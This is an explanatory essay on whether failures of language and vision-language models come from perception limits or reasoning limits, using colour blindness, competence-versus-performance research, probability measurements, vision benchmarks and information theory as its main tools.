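# Whether perception limits and reasoning limits can be told apart in language model failures

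## What a wrong answer leaves open

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give wrong answers for different reasons, and a wrong answer alone often does not show which reason applies. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light may be unable to tell red from green, or he may see that the light is red but fail to work out that he has to stop. A witness who only sees the car cross the line cannot tell which happened.

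A perception limit is a failure that occurs because a language model does not register a distinction in its input, while a reasoning limit is a failure to draw the right conclusion from distinctions the model has registered. A model registers a distinction if its internal state varies with that distinction in a way that later steps can use. "Perceive" and "reason" describe only functions here, and registering a distinction does not imply that the model experiences anything. Whether these are two kinds of failure, and which tests could separate them, depends a good deal on how the model turns an input into an answer.

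### From input to answer

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Leiden in summer, in which the common words stay whole but the city's name splits into "Lei" and "den". The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and works only with those numbers. It does not receive the L, the e and the i separately, which is why counting the letters in a word has become a standard example in this debate.

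The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens' lists to each token's list, and another step transforms each list separately. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The token "bank" has different hidden states after "river" and after "savings". The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text.

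Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This changes the computation because each token in the chain becomes input for later tokens, which gives the model more steps and a place to keep partial results.

Images go through more steps than text. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text and answers in text, divides a picture into small squares of pixels called patches. In many such models, a vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts those lists into the form that the language part uses for its tokens. LLaVA's developers joined a ready-made vision encoder to a ready-made language model in this way; LLaVA is one of the models that van Duijn and colleagues describe. The language part in such a system never receives the pixels, so if the encoder turns two different pictures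 into the same numbers, no later step can tell them apart.

### Four explanations of one mistake

Suppose somebody gives a vision-language model a photograph of a car at a red light and asks whether the car may go. The model answers yes.

The encoder may have produced much the same numbers for this red lamp as it would have for a green one, which would be a perception limit. Or the hidden states may differ between red and green without affecting the answer, which would be a failure to use that information. For example, "Yes" may be the usual reply to questions of this form in the training text, so that the model would have given it for either colour.

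If the photograph also shows a clock and a sign that permits a right turn on red except during school hours, a model could register the lamp, the sign and the clock, let all of them affect its answer, and still combine them wrongly, which is a reasoning limit. The task might also be to fill in a table of verdicts for forty cars at forty junctions. A model that works out every verdict correctly but loses its place in row thirty has an output limit, because it failed to write out or carry through an answer it already had.

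Each explanation predicts that something different will help.

| Explanation | What should help | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Perception limit | A larger or sharper image; a description of the lamp in words | More reasoning about the same image |
| Failure of use | A question that mentions the colour of the lamp; training in which the right answer depends on it | A sharper image |
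| Reasoning limit | A longer chain of thought; the traffic rule spelled out step by step | A sharper image |
| Output limit | A shorter or simpler answer format; a tool that fills in the table | A sharper image; the rule spelled out |

The faults in the table are harder to tell apart in practice. A chain of thought can fix a failure of use as well as a reasoning limit, because a model that first writes "the light is red" has put the neglected fact into its own input. A larger image can also fix a failure of use, by making the light a bigger part of what the encoder passes on. So when one remedy works, it narrows the possible explanations but may leave more than one. A remedy that fails is also inconclusive, since the model may have two faults and the remedy may have removed only one.

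Failure of use is the least familiar of the four. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss it for tasks in which a model has to predict what other people believe. Models often answer direct questions about a person's beliefs correctly, then play a game with that person as if they lacked this information. The textbook gives three possible explanations. The ability may be missing, it may be present but not used unless prompted, or the model may represent the beliefs without those representations affecting its choice of action. Prompts that tell the model to consider the other player's beliefs first do improve play, which fits the second explanation. The second and third explanations both count as failures of use, and to an outside observer either would look just like a missing ability.

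### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists describe this sort of problem by distinguishing competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics in the 1960s. Fluent English speakers lose track of a sentence like "the dog that bit the cat that the neighbour fed barked" because their working memory runs out, even though they know the grammar of relative clauses.

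Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, drawing on research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys without any apparent concern about where the toys will go. This could be because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or because they can't control their hands well. So psychologists devised a test that doesn't require infants to use their hands. They showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the infants stared measurably longer at the floating ones, showing that they knew unsupported objects should fall.

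Removing an obstacle does not always reveal a hidden competence. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, and the shape of their vocal tract could be the reason. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since he still failed when he didn't need to speak, Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. This case matters as much as the infant case because, without it, people could excuse any failure by claiming a hidden competence.

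Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without referring to what a system "knows", a word that is awkward to apply to a computer program. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

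These terms do not match the four explanations one to one, because the match depends on which competence is being tested. Firestone counts differences in input among the constraints on performance. Human vision, Firestone notes, is sharp and coloured only near the centre of gaze, while a digital image may be equally sharp all over, so a person and a machine shown the same photograph may be processing different images. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise list tokenization, prompt format and output constraints as things that can limit a language model's performance. A perception limit is therefore a constraint on performance in a test of reasoning, but in a test of eyesight it is what the examiner wants to measure, and a complicated question about the picture would interfere with measuring it. The older distinction is a reason not to interpret a failure too quickly, but it cannot be used to locate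 the failure.

### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

An auxiliary factor is anything outside the ability under test that makes a system fail the test. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a good score came from memorized answers, but they are slow to consider that an auxiliary factor may have caused a bad one. The article describes three ways such factors can cause failure.

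One is a task demand, something the test requires besides the ability in question. Their example is a dispute over analogies between strings of letters: if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? (MNQ, since the last letter moves on by two.) Webb and colleagues had found that language models matched or beat the average person on a range of analogy problems, including these. Lewis and Mitchell then gave models an alphabet in shuffled order, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires the solver to count positions in the new alphabet, which the models of that time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. Both sides accept that performance dropped but disagree about why.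 This could be tested by giving the models a tool that counts for them and checking whether they then solve the analogies.

The amount of computation a model may use for an answer is another factor. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can run its internal state through the same layers as many times as the user chooses, without writing any intermediate text. Millière and Rathkopf test it on a sentence about somebody who puts glow sticks in mason jars and has to buy larger jars because the blanks were too big. The input and the network stay the same, but the model assigns more probability to "jars" as the missing word after a few rounds and more to "glow sticks" after further rounds.

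Millière and Rathkopf take the later success as a sign that the competence was there from the start. That seems right if competence means capacity under ideal conditions, but the conclusion depends heavily on that definition. A student who can multiply large numbers on paper but not in her head is competent at multiplication by this standard, though an examiner testing mental arithmetic would mark her differently. A more cautious claim is that a reasoning limit always holds relative to a given amount of computation, which anyone reporting the limit should state.

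The last factor is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2). The network first memorized its training examples and later formed a general circuit for computing the sums. For a while it had both, and the memorized answers interfered with its performance on new problems. Its scores on those problems reflected what the general circuit could do only after further training removed the memorized answers. A tester who looked only at the network's answers before then would have concluded that it could not add. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the most direct way to identify an auxiliary factor is to look inside the model.

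### Measuring probabilities instead of asking

A modest way of looking inside is to read the probabilities a model assigns instead of asking it a question. The probability of a whole string of words is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before:

P(w₁ … wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁)

A researcher with access to a model's word probabilities can check whether it treats two sentences differently without needing it to understand any instructions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next. Both methods seem to test the same piece of grammar, but asking also requires the model to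 interpret a request and report on its own predictions. Across six models, measuring the probabilities directly generally gave better or similar results.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such extra demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children, or whether weak models do equally badly however they are tested. For grammar, they used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the direct test, a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In the prompted test, it reads both sentences and must reply "1" or "2". They ran each pair in both orders so that a bias toward "1" would not be mistaken for knowledge of grammar. They made the same comparison for predicting the last word of a passage.

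A second comparison was between answering freely and choosing from given options. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. The researchers either read what the model wrote or compared the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. On all four kinds of task, the more demanding method gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with less training and fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

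The grammar items give fairly direct evidence about perception. A model that reliably gives the correct sentence the higher probability has distinguished "chair" from "chairs", so if it then replies with the wrong form, the failure occurs at a later step. The coat problem gives weaker evidence. A model may rank $1.50 above $3 and still rank some other wrong price above both, so choosing between two options is also easier than producing the answer. Hu and Frank maintain that a test with fewer demands is purer but not necessarily easier. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while putting the same sums in a story changes what else the test demands. They also mention a study by West and colleagues in which free answers scored higher than multiple choice, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately hard to reject.

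The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies can withdraw. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Hu and Frank's results come from openly available models, including Llama-2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters, which are weak by 2026 standards. If the trend they found continues, the gap should be small in current systems on tasks as simple as theirs, but it may well reappear on tasks that are as hard for current systems as theirs were for Llama-2.

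### Why the diagnosis matters

Developers who misdiagnose a failure will spend money on the wrong fix. If a model's vision encoder merges two colours, more training on logic puzzles won't help. A finer encoder won't help either if the model already encodes the colours separately but doesn't use that information. Users can also respond differently depending on the limit they suspect. They can describe the picture in text if they suspect a perception limit, or ask for the steps or allow more tokens for reasoning if they suspect a reasoning limit.

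Forecasts depend even more on the diagnosis. Suppose a model fails 40 out of 100 picture puzzles. If most of those failures are perception limits, the model can already do the reasoning but gets poor input, and a better encoder could raise the score abruptly with no advance in reasoning. An observer who blamed weak reasoning would expect slow progress and be surprised by the jump. If most are reasoning limits, a better encoder will help little. A single failure can also involve both limits. Suppose the encoder loses a needed detail in 30 of the 40 puzzles, and in 12 of those the model would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the detail anyway. Perfect input would then fix only 18 of the 30, and the reasoning limits in the other 12 would become visible only after someone fixed the perception.

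## Colour blindness as the clear case of a perception limit

Red-green colour blindness makes people fail some very easy tasks, such as picking the ripe tomatoes out of a bowl, and their reasoning plays no part in the failure. Physiologists also understand its cause in more detail than anyone understands the causes of most language model failures. Colour blindness is therefore a good case for working out how to recognise a perception limit from behaviour.

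### How the eye loses a distinction

Colour vision depends on three types of light-sensitive cell in the retina, called cones. L cones are most sensitive to long wavelengths, M cones to medium ones and S cones to short ones. A single cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs, so a strong light at a wavelength it absorbs poorly can produce the same response as a weak light at a wavelength it absorbs well. If a light has energy E(λ) at each wavelength λ, and cones of type i have sensitivity sᵢ(λ), the response is

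Rᵢ = ∫ E(λ) sᵢ(λ) dλ

The later stages of vision receive only the responses of the three types of cone cell in the eye. So two physically different lights that produce the same three responses look identical to everyone, which is why a screen can show yellow by mixing red and green light.

Suppose one light produces L, M and S cone responses of 60, 30 and 5, and another produces 40, 30 and 5. Most people can tell them apart. A person without L cones has responses of 30 and 5 to both, and nothing later in the visual system can separate them. In milder colour blindness, the L cones are present but their sensitivity has shifted towards that of the M cones. The two lights might then produce L responses of 34 and 32. A person with this condition can still tell them apart in good conditions but will make mistakes when the light is dim or the patches are small.

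People who lack L cones have protanopia, those who lack M cones have deuteranopia, and those who lack S cones have tritanopia. Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) report in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* that about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have some colour vision deficiency.

The usual test for red-green deficiencies is a set of plates that Shinobu Ishihara published in 1917. Each plate is a field of coloured dots, some of which form a digit. The dots vary in size and lightness all over the plate, so only their hue separates the digit from the background. These are some of the expected readings in the answer key that Hayashi and colleagues used:

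| Normal vision | Protanopia | Deuteranopia |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 26 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | no digit | no digit |
| no digit | 5 | 5 |

The test requires almost no reasoning. A person has to know the digits and name one. Somebody who correctly reads the plate that everybody reads as 12 has understood the instructions, can recognize digits and is willing to answer. If that person then misses the 2, the colours are the likely reason.

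### How Dalton found out

People can't discover a distinction they fail to perceive just by looking, because nothing looks missing. The chemist John Dalton, who described his own colour blindness in a lecture in 1794, had to infer it. A geranium flower that other people called pink looked sky-blue to him in daylight. In 1792 he happened to see it by candlelight, and it looked red. He asked his friends whether they saw the same striking change, and only his brother did, so he concluded that the two of them saw colours differently from other people.

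Dalton wrongly believed that he was colour blind because the fluid inside his eyes was blue and absorbed red light. He asked for his eyes to be examined after his death, and in 1844 his doctor examined them and found the fluid clear. In 1995 researchers analysed DNA from the preserved remains and found that Dalton had lacked the M pigment. Comparing his answers with other people's had been enough to show that he had a deficit, but locating it required examining the eye itself.

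### Four marks

Colour blindness suggests four marks by which an observer might recognize a perception limit:

- The failure follows the distinction and not the difficulty of the inference.
- It vanishes when another channel carries the distinction.
- Reasoning about the distinction from other people's testimony stays intact.
- More thinking about the same input does not help.

The last row of the answer key illustrates a failure that depends on which colours a person can tell apart. People with normal vision see no digit on that plate, while people with red-green deficiencies read a 5. If colour-blind people were simply worse at finding digits among dots, they should be worse at finding the 5 too. By contrast, a student who makes more mistakes as multiplications get longer, whatever the ink colour, has trouble with the inference.

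Traffic lights signal stop and go by position as well as colour, with red at the top and green at the bottom. A driver who confuses the colours can use position to stop correctly, which shows that he knows the rule. This test is easy to misuse because presenting the information in another form often gives extra help. Telling the driver "the lamp that means stop is on" identifies the colour but also applies the rule for him. A fair substitute would tell him only which lamp is lit.

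More thinking does not help a person read a plate if every dot of the digit looks like the background to them. Thinking did help Dalton, but he was using new input from candlelight and his friends' answers. This mark also applies to plain ignorance, since nobody can work out the name of a stranger's dog by thinking. The other marks are needed to distinguish ignorance from colour blindness, which is a reason not to rely on any single mark.

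### What people know about colours they cannot tell apart

The claim about testimony needs the most evidence, and psychologists have collected a good deal. For *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Cooper asked people to rank all pairs of nine colours by similarity. The participants had normal vision, had one of three types of colour blindness, or had been blind from birth. Sighted participants ranked the pairs both from the colour names alone and from the colours themselves. Shepard and Cooper then used multidimensional scaling to map each group's rankings, placing colours closer together the more similar the group judged them to be.

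Everyone with any colour vision produced Newton's colour circle, in which red lies next to orange and far from green, when they judged colours by name. When they judged colour samples, people with normal vision produced the same circle, but the colour-blind participants' circle collapsed along its red-green dimension. The colour-blind participants could therefore place red and green correctly from the words but failed to separate the colours when they saw them. This is close to an ideal demonstration of a perception limit, because the judgement stayed the same and only the form of the input changed.

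The results for people with even less colour vision are more mixed. A rod monochromat, who has no working cones and sees only shades of grey, roughly matched people with normal vision when judging colour names. The totally blind participants all fell outside the normal range, although some overlapped with the colour-blind group. People can evidently learn most of the structure of colour from testimony, but these participants did not learn all of it.

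Shepard and Cooper thought that colour names and colour appearances draw on one internal representation. In *Semantic and Perceptual Representations of Color*, Sayim, Jameson and colleagues (2005) think the colour-blind results count against this, and propose separate representations for words and appearances, linked by a naming process. They also found that this link can be loose. When 47 people named the same tile twice within a few minutes, next to different tiles each time, only 23% gave a greenish tile the same name both times, and only 21% did so for a reddish one. If Sayim and colleagues are right, correct use of colour words is poor evidence that a person or a model can tell colours apart.

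Blind people know more about colour than which colours are similar. *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study in which blind participants didn't always agree with sighted ones that bananas are yellow, but reasoned just as they did about why bananas have the colour they have and whether two bananas are likely to share it. Brain imaging suggests that colour knowledge can have a different basis in blind and sighted people. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports an experiment in which people judged the similarity of colour words. Brain activity reflected these similarities in the visual cortex of sighted participants and in language-related regions of blind ones.

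Colour-blind people also associate mostly the same emotions with colours as other people do, except for purple. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that the two groups' patterns of association correlated at 0.82 for colour words and 0.80 for colour patches, but at only 0.07 and 0.09 for purple. People with protanopia often mistake purple for blue, which could explain the result for patches. The similar result for the word "purple" suggests that a lifetime of seeing a colour differently can also change what its name brings to mind.

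In the philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room and studied the world through a black-and-white screen. She could explain why some people read a 3 on an Ishihara plate where others read an 8, but she could not read the plate on her own screen, because the hues are missing. Similarly, a language model that explains the Ishihara test well has shown that it knows about colour, but not that it can discriminate colours. Philosophers dispute whether Mary learns a new fact when she first sees red, but the distinction between perception and reasoning does not depend on the answer.

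### A model with nothing but testimony

A language model trained only on text gets all its information about colour from what people have written. *Statistical or embodied* (2025), a study in *Cognitive Science* by Douglas Guilbeault, Ethan Nadler and colleagues, compared such a model with people. They wanted to know whether the statistics of language are enough to learn colour metaphors, or whether people draw on bodily experience of colour.

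Stanford University's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* describes a study of more than 500 men with normal vision and more than 150 colour-blind men. They chose, from a dozen colours, the ones that best and least matched various terms, including emotions, school subjects, numbers and made-up words such as "gricker". The researchers also put each question to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 more than 100 times. For a given term, about 20% to 40% of the men in both groups chose the same colour, compared with about 8% expected by chance. The most common choices were blue for "math" and grey for "gricker".

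GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but its associations differed from people's. It linked "math" with blue even more strongly than people did, and it overwhelmingly associated "gricker" with green. Overall, the colour-blind and colour-seeing groups shared more associations with each other than either did with the model. GPT-3.5 also did badly at naming opposites. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", while the model chose purple. It frequently failed to explain new metaphors coherently. USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, gives "the meeting made him burgundy" as an example of such a metaphor. Professional painters, who were included in this part of the study, were the most likely to explain these metaphors through their experience of colour.

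Guilbeault argues in AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026) that if colour-blind people got their colour associations from language alone, one would expect them to resemble the model more than they did. Colour-blind people still see some colours, or at least shades of grey, and they have emotions and hear sounds, which could also shape their associations. This makes the group weaker evidence about testimony, since some of what looks like learning from words may come from what they can see. People blind from birth would have been a better comparison.

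The study is weaker evidence about language models in general. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the study came out, and its trouble with opposites could be a reasoning limit. Inverting an association takes a step of inference, and a weak reasoner might fail at it even with perfect colour vision. The study found a difference between the model and the people, but it did not vary perception and reasoning separately, so it cannot show which of them accounts for the difference.

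### BlindTest

Several groups have built eye tests for vision-language models. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential one, BlindTest. Its seven tasks use simple shapes and include judging whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, identifying which letter of a word has a red oval around it, and counting the single-colour paths that join two stations on a small subway map. The researchers avoided standard eye charts, partly because GPT-4o already did very well on them.

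Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58%, where guessing would give 24% and the researchers expected people to score 100%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. On the two-circle task the models averaged 87%, and GPT-4o still made mistakes when the gap was as wide as a circle's radius. These scores no longer show what models can do, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

Some of the results fit a perception limit. The models could read the words and recognize a red circle separately, but they often named the wrong letter when the circle was on the word. Most models improved when the shapes were further apart. Claude 3 Sonnet gained 63 percentage points on counting circles in the simplified images, although the counting procedure was the same. Models that write out long reasoning did no better than ordinary ones, scoring 71.6% against 72.8%.

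GPT-4o's results on the crossing lines don't fit the blurred-vision explanation so well. Its accuracy was around 30% both when the lines were closest together on average and when they were furthest apart. If blurred vision were the only cause, accuracy should have been higher when the lines were further apart.

The seven tasks also differ in how much reasoning they need. Saying whether two circles overlap takes hardly any. Counting the paths on a subway map means following each path, remembering which ones are done and keeping a total, so some of the errors behind the 49% average on that task could come from losing track. Even failures on the circle task do not show that information is lost at the input, because Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that the vision encoders of two small models retained enough information to solve it.

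### HueManity

*HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) came closer to removing reasoning altogether. Its 83,850 dot patterns, in the style of Ishihara plates, each hide two characters. The patterns use 25 pairs of colours that people can tell apart. The easier task used two-digit numbers, and the harder one mixed digits with capital and small letters. Models also saw the same characters as plain white shapes on black, with the same question and answer format. This plain version works like the Ishihara plate that everyone reads as 12. Sixteen people took part, and the researchers trained ResNet-50, an older image classifier with no language part, on 2,000 of the patterns.

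| | Numbers, plain | Numbers, dots | Mixed characters, plain | Mixed characters, dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 99.4% | – | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 96.5% | – | 94.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 33.6% | 80% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 19.0% | 72.4% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0.4% | 82.2% | 0% |

Of the tests described here, the colour blindness test gives the best evidence for a perception limit. The models read plain numbers perfectly, so they could follow the instructions. Reading the dots requires grouping them into a shape, which could be called a kind of inference, but ResNet-50 learned to do it without any steps that resemble deliberate reasoning.

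Refusals and image size both complicate this case. Some models described the picture as an Ishihara test without trying to read it, or said they could not do the task, and a refusal doesn't show what the model registered. Shrinking the images also improved results. On a sample of 100 images, GPT-4.1 rose from 34% to 49% when the width fell from 900 to 300 pixels, and GPT-4.1 mini rose from 18% to 39%. Grover and colleagues compare this to squinting, which blurs the dots and leaves the overall shape. Shrinking an image cannot add information, so the larger image must already have contained the distinction in a form that these models could not extract.

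HueManity provides little evidence on whether more thinking helps, because its prompts allowed only an answer in a fixed format. Showing the models solved examples first did not help much. With five examples, GPT-4.1 scored 31% and GPT-4.1 mini fell to 6%.

### Do You See Me

*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) is a benchmark based on tests psychologists use for human visual perception. It has 2,612 questions about flat drawings and realistic three-dimensional scenes. Models count shapes, find a pattern in a noisy background, recognize altered letters, or choose the piece that completes a partial figure. Fifteen people averaged about 96%. According to the abstract, top models average below 50%, but in the detailed results Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 56% on the flat drawings and GPT-4o scored 55% on the scenes.

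Asking models to reason step by step helped on the benchmark's spatial grids and altered letters, which are fairly easy to put into words, but often hurt on tasks that required comparing whole shapes. Similarly, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored higher than GPT-4o on altered letters in flat drawings (54% against 32%) but lower on matching figures that differ slightly in size or rotation (66% against 75%). The two models differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison is only suggestive. Kanade and Ganu's explanation is that a written description of a shape loses detail, and the model then reasons about its own poor description.

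If step-by-step reasoning improves results on a supposed test of perception, some of the earlier failures were probably not perception limits. The model had enough visual information to do better but needed the extra steps to use it. Spatial grids should therefore count as a mixed test of perception and reasoning. The tasks with whole shapes look more like colour blindness, as does the study's finding that accuracy fell as objects shrank towards the size of a patch, typically 14 by 14 pixels.

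The answer format also affects the score. GPT-4o counted shapes correctly 23% of the time when it had to produce a number and 42% of the time when it could choose from a list. Kanade and Ganu infer that the model exploits cues in the options, but random guessing may be a simpler explanation. If the list had four options, a model that could identify the answer 23% of the time and guessed otherwise would score 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.25, or about 42%. The higher score could then come from lucky guesses alone, without better perception or any use of cues in the options.

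Kanade and Ganu also looked for the opposite error, where a model answers correctly despite misperceiving the picture. They examined the reasoning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for 150 picture puzzles from existing logic tests. In 29% of its correct answers, the reasoning included a mistake about what was in the picture. A score on such puzzles can therefore overstate how well a model perceives, as well as understate how well it reasons.

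### The real Ishihara plates

Hayashi and colleagues showed six models genuine Ishihara plates and told them to imagine having a particular type of colour vision and report the number they would see. All the models had first shown that they could explain the test and the colour vision deficiencies. GPT-4o read 90.5% of the plates correctly when asked to respond with normal vision, but it gave the expected number for only 23.6% when asked to respond as a person with protanopia and 5.9% as a person with deuteranopia. Descriptions of the deficiency and worked examples made little consistent difference.

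The figure of 5.9% appears repeatedly in the results. It is one plate out of the seventeen that have a digit for people with red-green deficiencies. A model that ignores the instruction and reports what normal vision would show gets exactly one of these right, the plate that everybody reads as 12. The answers of another model, mPLUG-Owl3, follow this pattern.

Of the four tests, the one using colour blindness plates is the poorest test of perception. A model that reads an 8 correctly has perceived the digit. To answer that somebody with protanopia would see a 3, it must work out which dots would merge for that person and what shape would remain. This inference is demanding, and most people with normal vision could not make it just by looking either. Mary could calculate the answer from measurements of the dots, given enough time, without ever seeing the colours. Hayashi and colleagues say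 openly that they are testing this ability to respond as other people would. Their conclusion that models lack a way of representing other people's perception may well be correct, but it is not about the models' own perception.

### An eye that training can change

Colour blindness stops being a good guide to a model's perception limits when those limits come from training. Practice does not give a person a missing type of cone, but a vision encoder's sensitivities come from its training examples, and more training can change them. Grover and colleagues suggest that encoders trained to match pictures with descriptions may lose fine detail because the descriptions seldom depend on it. If so, the training text partly determines what the model can see.

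The evidence on how far training can improve perception is mixed. Grover and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on 500 dot patterns. It still read none of the hidden characters, and its score on plain characters fell from 80% to 0% because it had learned to answer with two plausible characters whatever the picture showed. They infer that the architecture may be the cause. That seems premature after 500 examples, since ResNet-50 was trained on four times as many, with far more passes through them. Hayashi and colleagues trained a version of the Qwen model on 10,000 synthetic plates from Grover's group. It then read 71% of the real plates under normal vision, compared with 29% for a related Qwen model without that training. Kanade and Ganu raised another Qwen model's score from 41% to 52% by training it on about 67,000 examples of their own tasks.

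Training on dot patterns can also change more than a model's perception. Hayashi and colleagues asked models to diagnose a person's type of colour vision from the number the person reported. The Qwen model without this training was right for 4% of the normal readings and 86% of the protanopia readings. The trained one was right for 86% and 0% respectively, apparently because it had come to favour the diagnosis "normal". Better scores after training therefore do not show that only perception has improved, since the training may also have changed how the model answers.

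## Information that is missing and information that cannot be used

A person without L cones cannot tell apart two lights that differ only in their effect on L cones, however long he thinks about them. This gives a strict definition of a perception limit that works for any system: two inputs that differ in the relevant respect produce the same internal representation. If r(x) is the representation of an input x, and g is whatever the system computes afterwards, then

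if r(x₁) = r(x₂), then g(r(x₁)) = g(r(x₂))

Once a processing step turns two different inputs into the same output, no later step that receives only that output can tell them apart, whether it is one more layer of a network or a chain of thought ten thousand tokens long. For example, software that converts photographs to greyscale can turn a red lamp and a green lamp of equal lightness into the same grey. A model that receives only the grey version must treat the two lamps alike. If it picks its words partly at random, its answers may vary, but any given answer is as likely for one lamp as for the other.

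### Counting what each step loses

Most losses are partial, and information theory provides a way to measure them. The entropy of a fact Y is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a card that is equally likely to be any of four colours has 2 bits. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y.

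Let Y be the fact a question asks about, X the input, R the representation and A the answer. If the system computes R from X alone and A from R alone, then

I(Y;A) ≤ I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;X)

By the data processing inequality, R can't contain more information about Y than X does. R is a function of X (perhaps with some random noise), so somebody who already has X learns nothing more about Y from R. X and R together therefore contain exactly as much information about Y as X does, and R alone can't contain more than the pair. By the same argument, A can't contain more information about Y than R does.

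Suppose a model has to name the colour of a card that is equally likely to be red, green, blue or yellow. Its encoder gives red and green cards the same numbers. Its later layers output "red" for both, and "blue" for both blue and yellow cards.

| Stage | Colours still distinct | Information about the colour | Best accuracy possible from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | All four | 2 bits | 100% |
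| Representation | Blue, yellow, and red-or-green | 1.5 bits | 75% |
| Answer | Red-or-green and blue-or-yellow | 1 bit | 50% |

The representation fully determines the card half of the time and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty the other half, so the encoder loses 0.5 bits on average. The later layers lose another 0.5 bits. Training the later layers better could raise the score from 50% to 75%, but a higher score would require a different encoder.

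Accuracy does not measure how much information the answers contain. If the later layers kept blue and yellow apart but always swapped their names, the answers would contain 1.5 bits, but only a quarter of them would be right. Conversely, if 90% of the cards were red, a model that always answered "red" would be right 90% of the time, but its answers would contain no information about the cards' colors.

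The inequality also explains why more thinking about the same input does not cure colour blindness. A chain of thought is computed from R, so it can't contain anything about the card that R lacks. But a chain of thought can help a model that looks again, as Dalton did when he viewed his geranium by candlelight. If the model can crop and enlarge the picture and encode it a second time, the new numbers also belong in R, and they may separate cards that the first encoding merged.

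### An encrypted message

The strict definition is too strict for most purposes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information, in Shannon's sense, with the opponent's plans because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anybody without it.

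Neural networks seldom turn two different pictures into exactly the same numbers, so almost any difference between pictures remains somewhere in the representation. But a model may be unable to use that information. GPT-4.1 read more of HueManity's dot patterns when the images were smaller, although shrinking an image cannot add information.

Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer. They start from a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to carry out. Each rule f takes an input x and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. A rule pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so giving the truth a probability of ½ costs 1 bit and giving it ¼ costs 2. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty any rule in V can reach, and usable information is the reduction in that penalty when the observer receives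 the input:

Hᵥ(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

∅ stands for no input. If V contains every possible rule, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality no longer holds. For example, if t is decryption and V contains only rules for understanding plain language, Iᵥ(X → Y) is close to zero for the encrypted text X, while Iᵥ(t(X) → Y) may be large.

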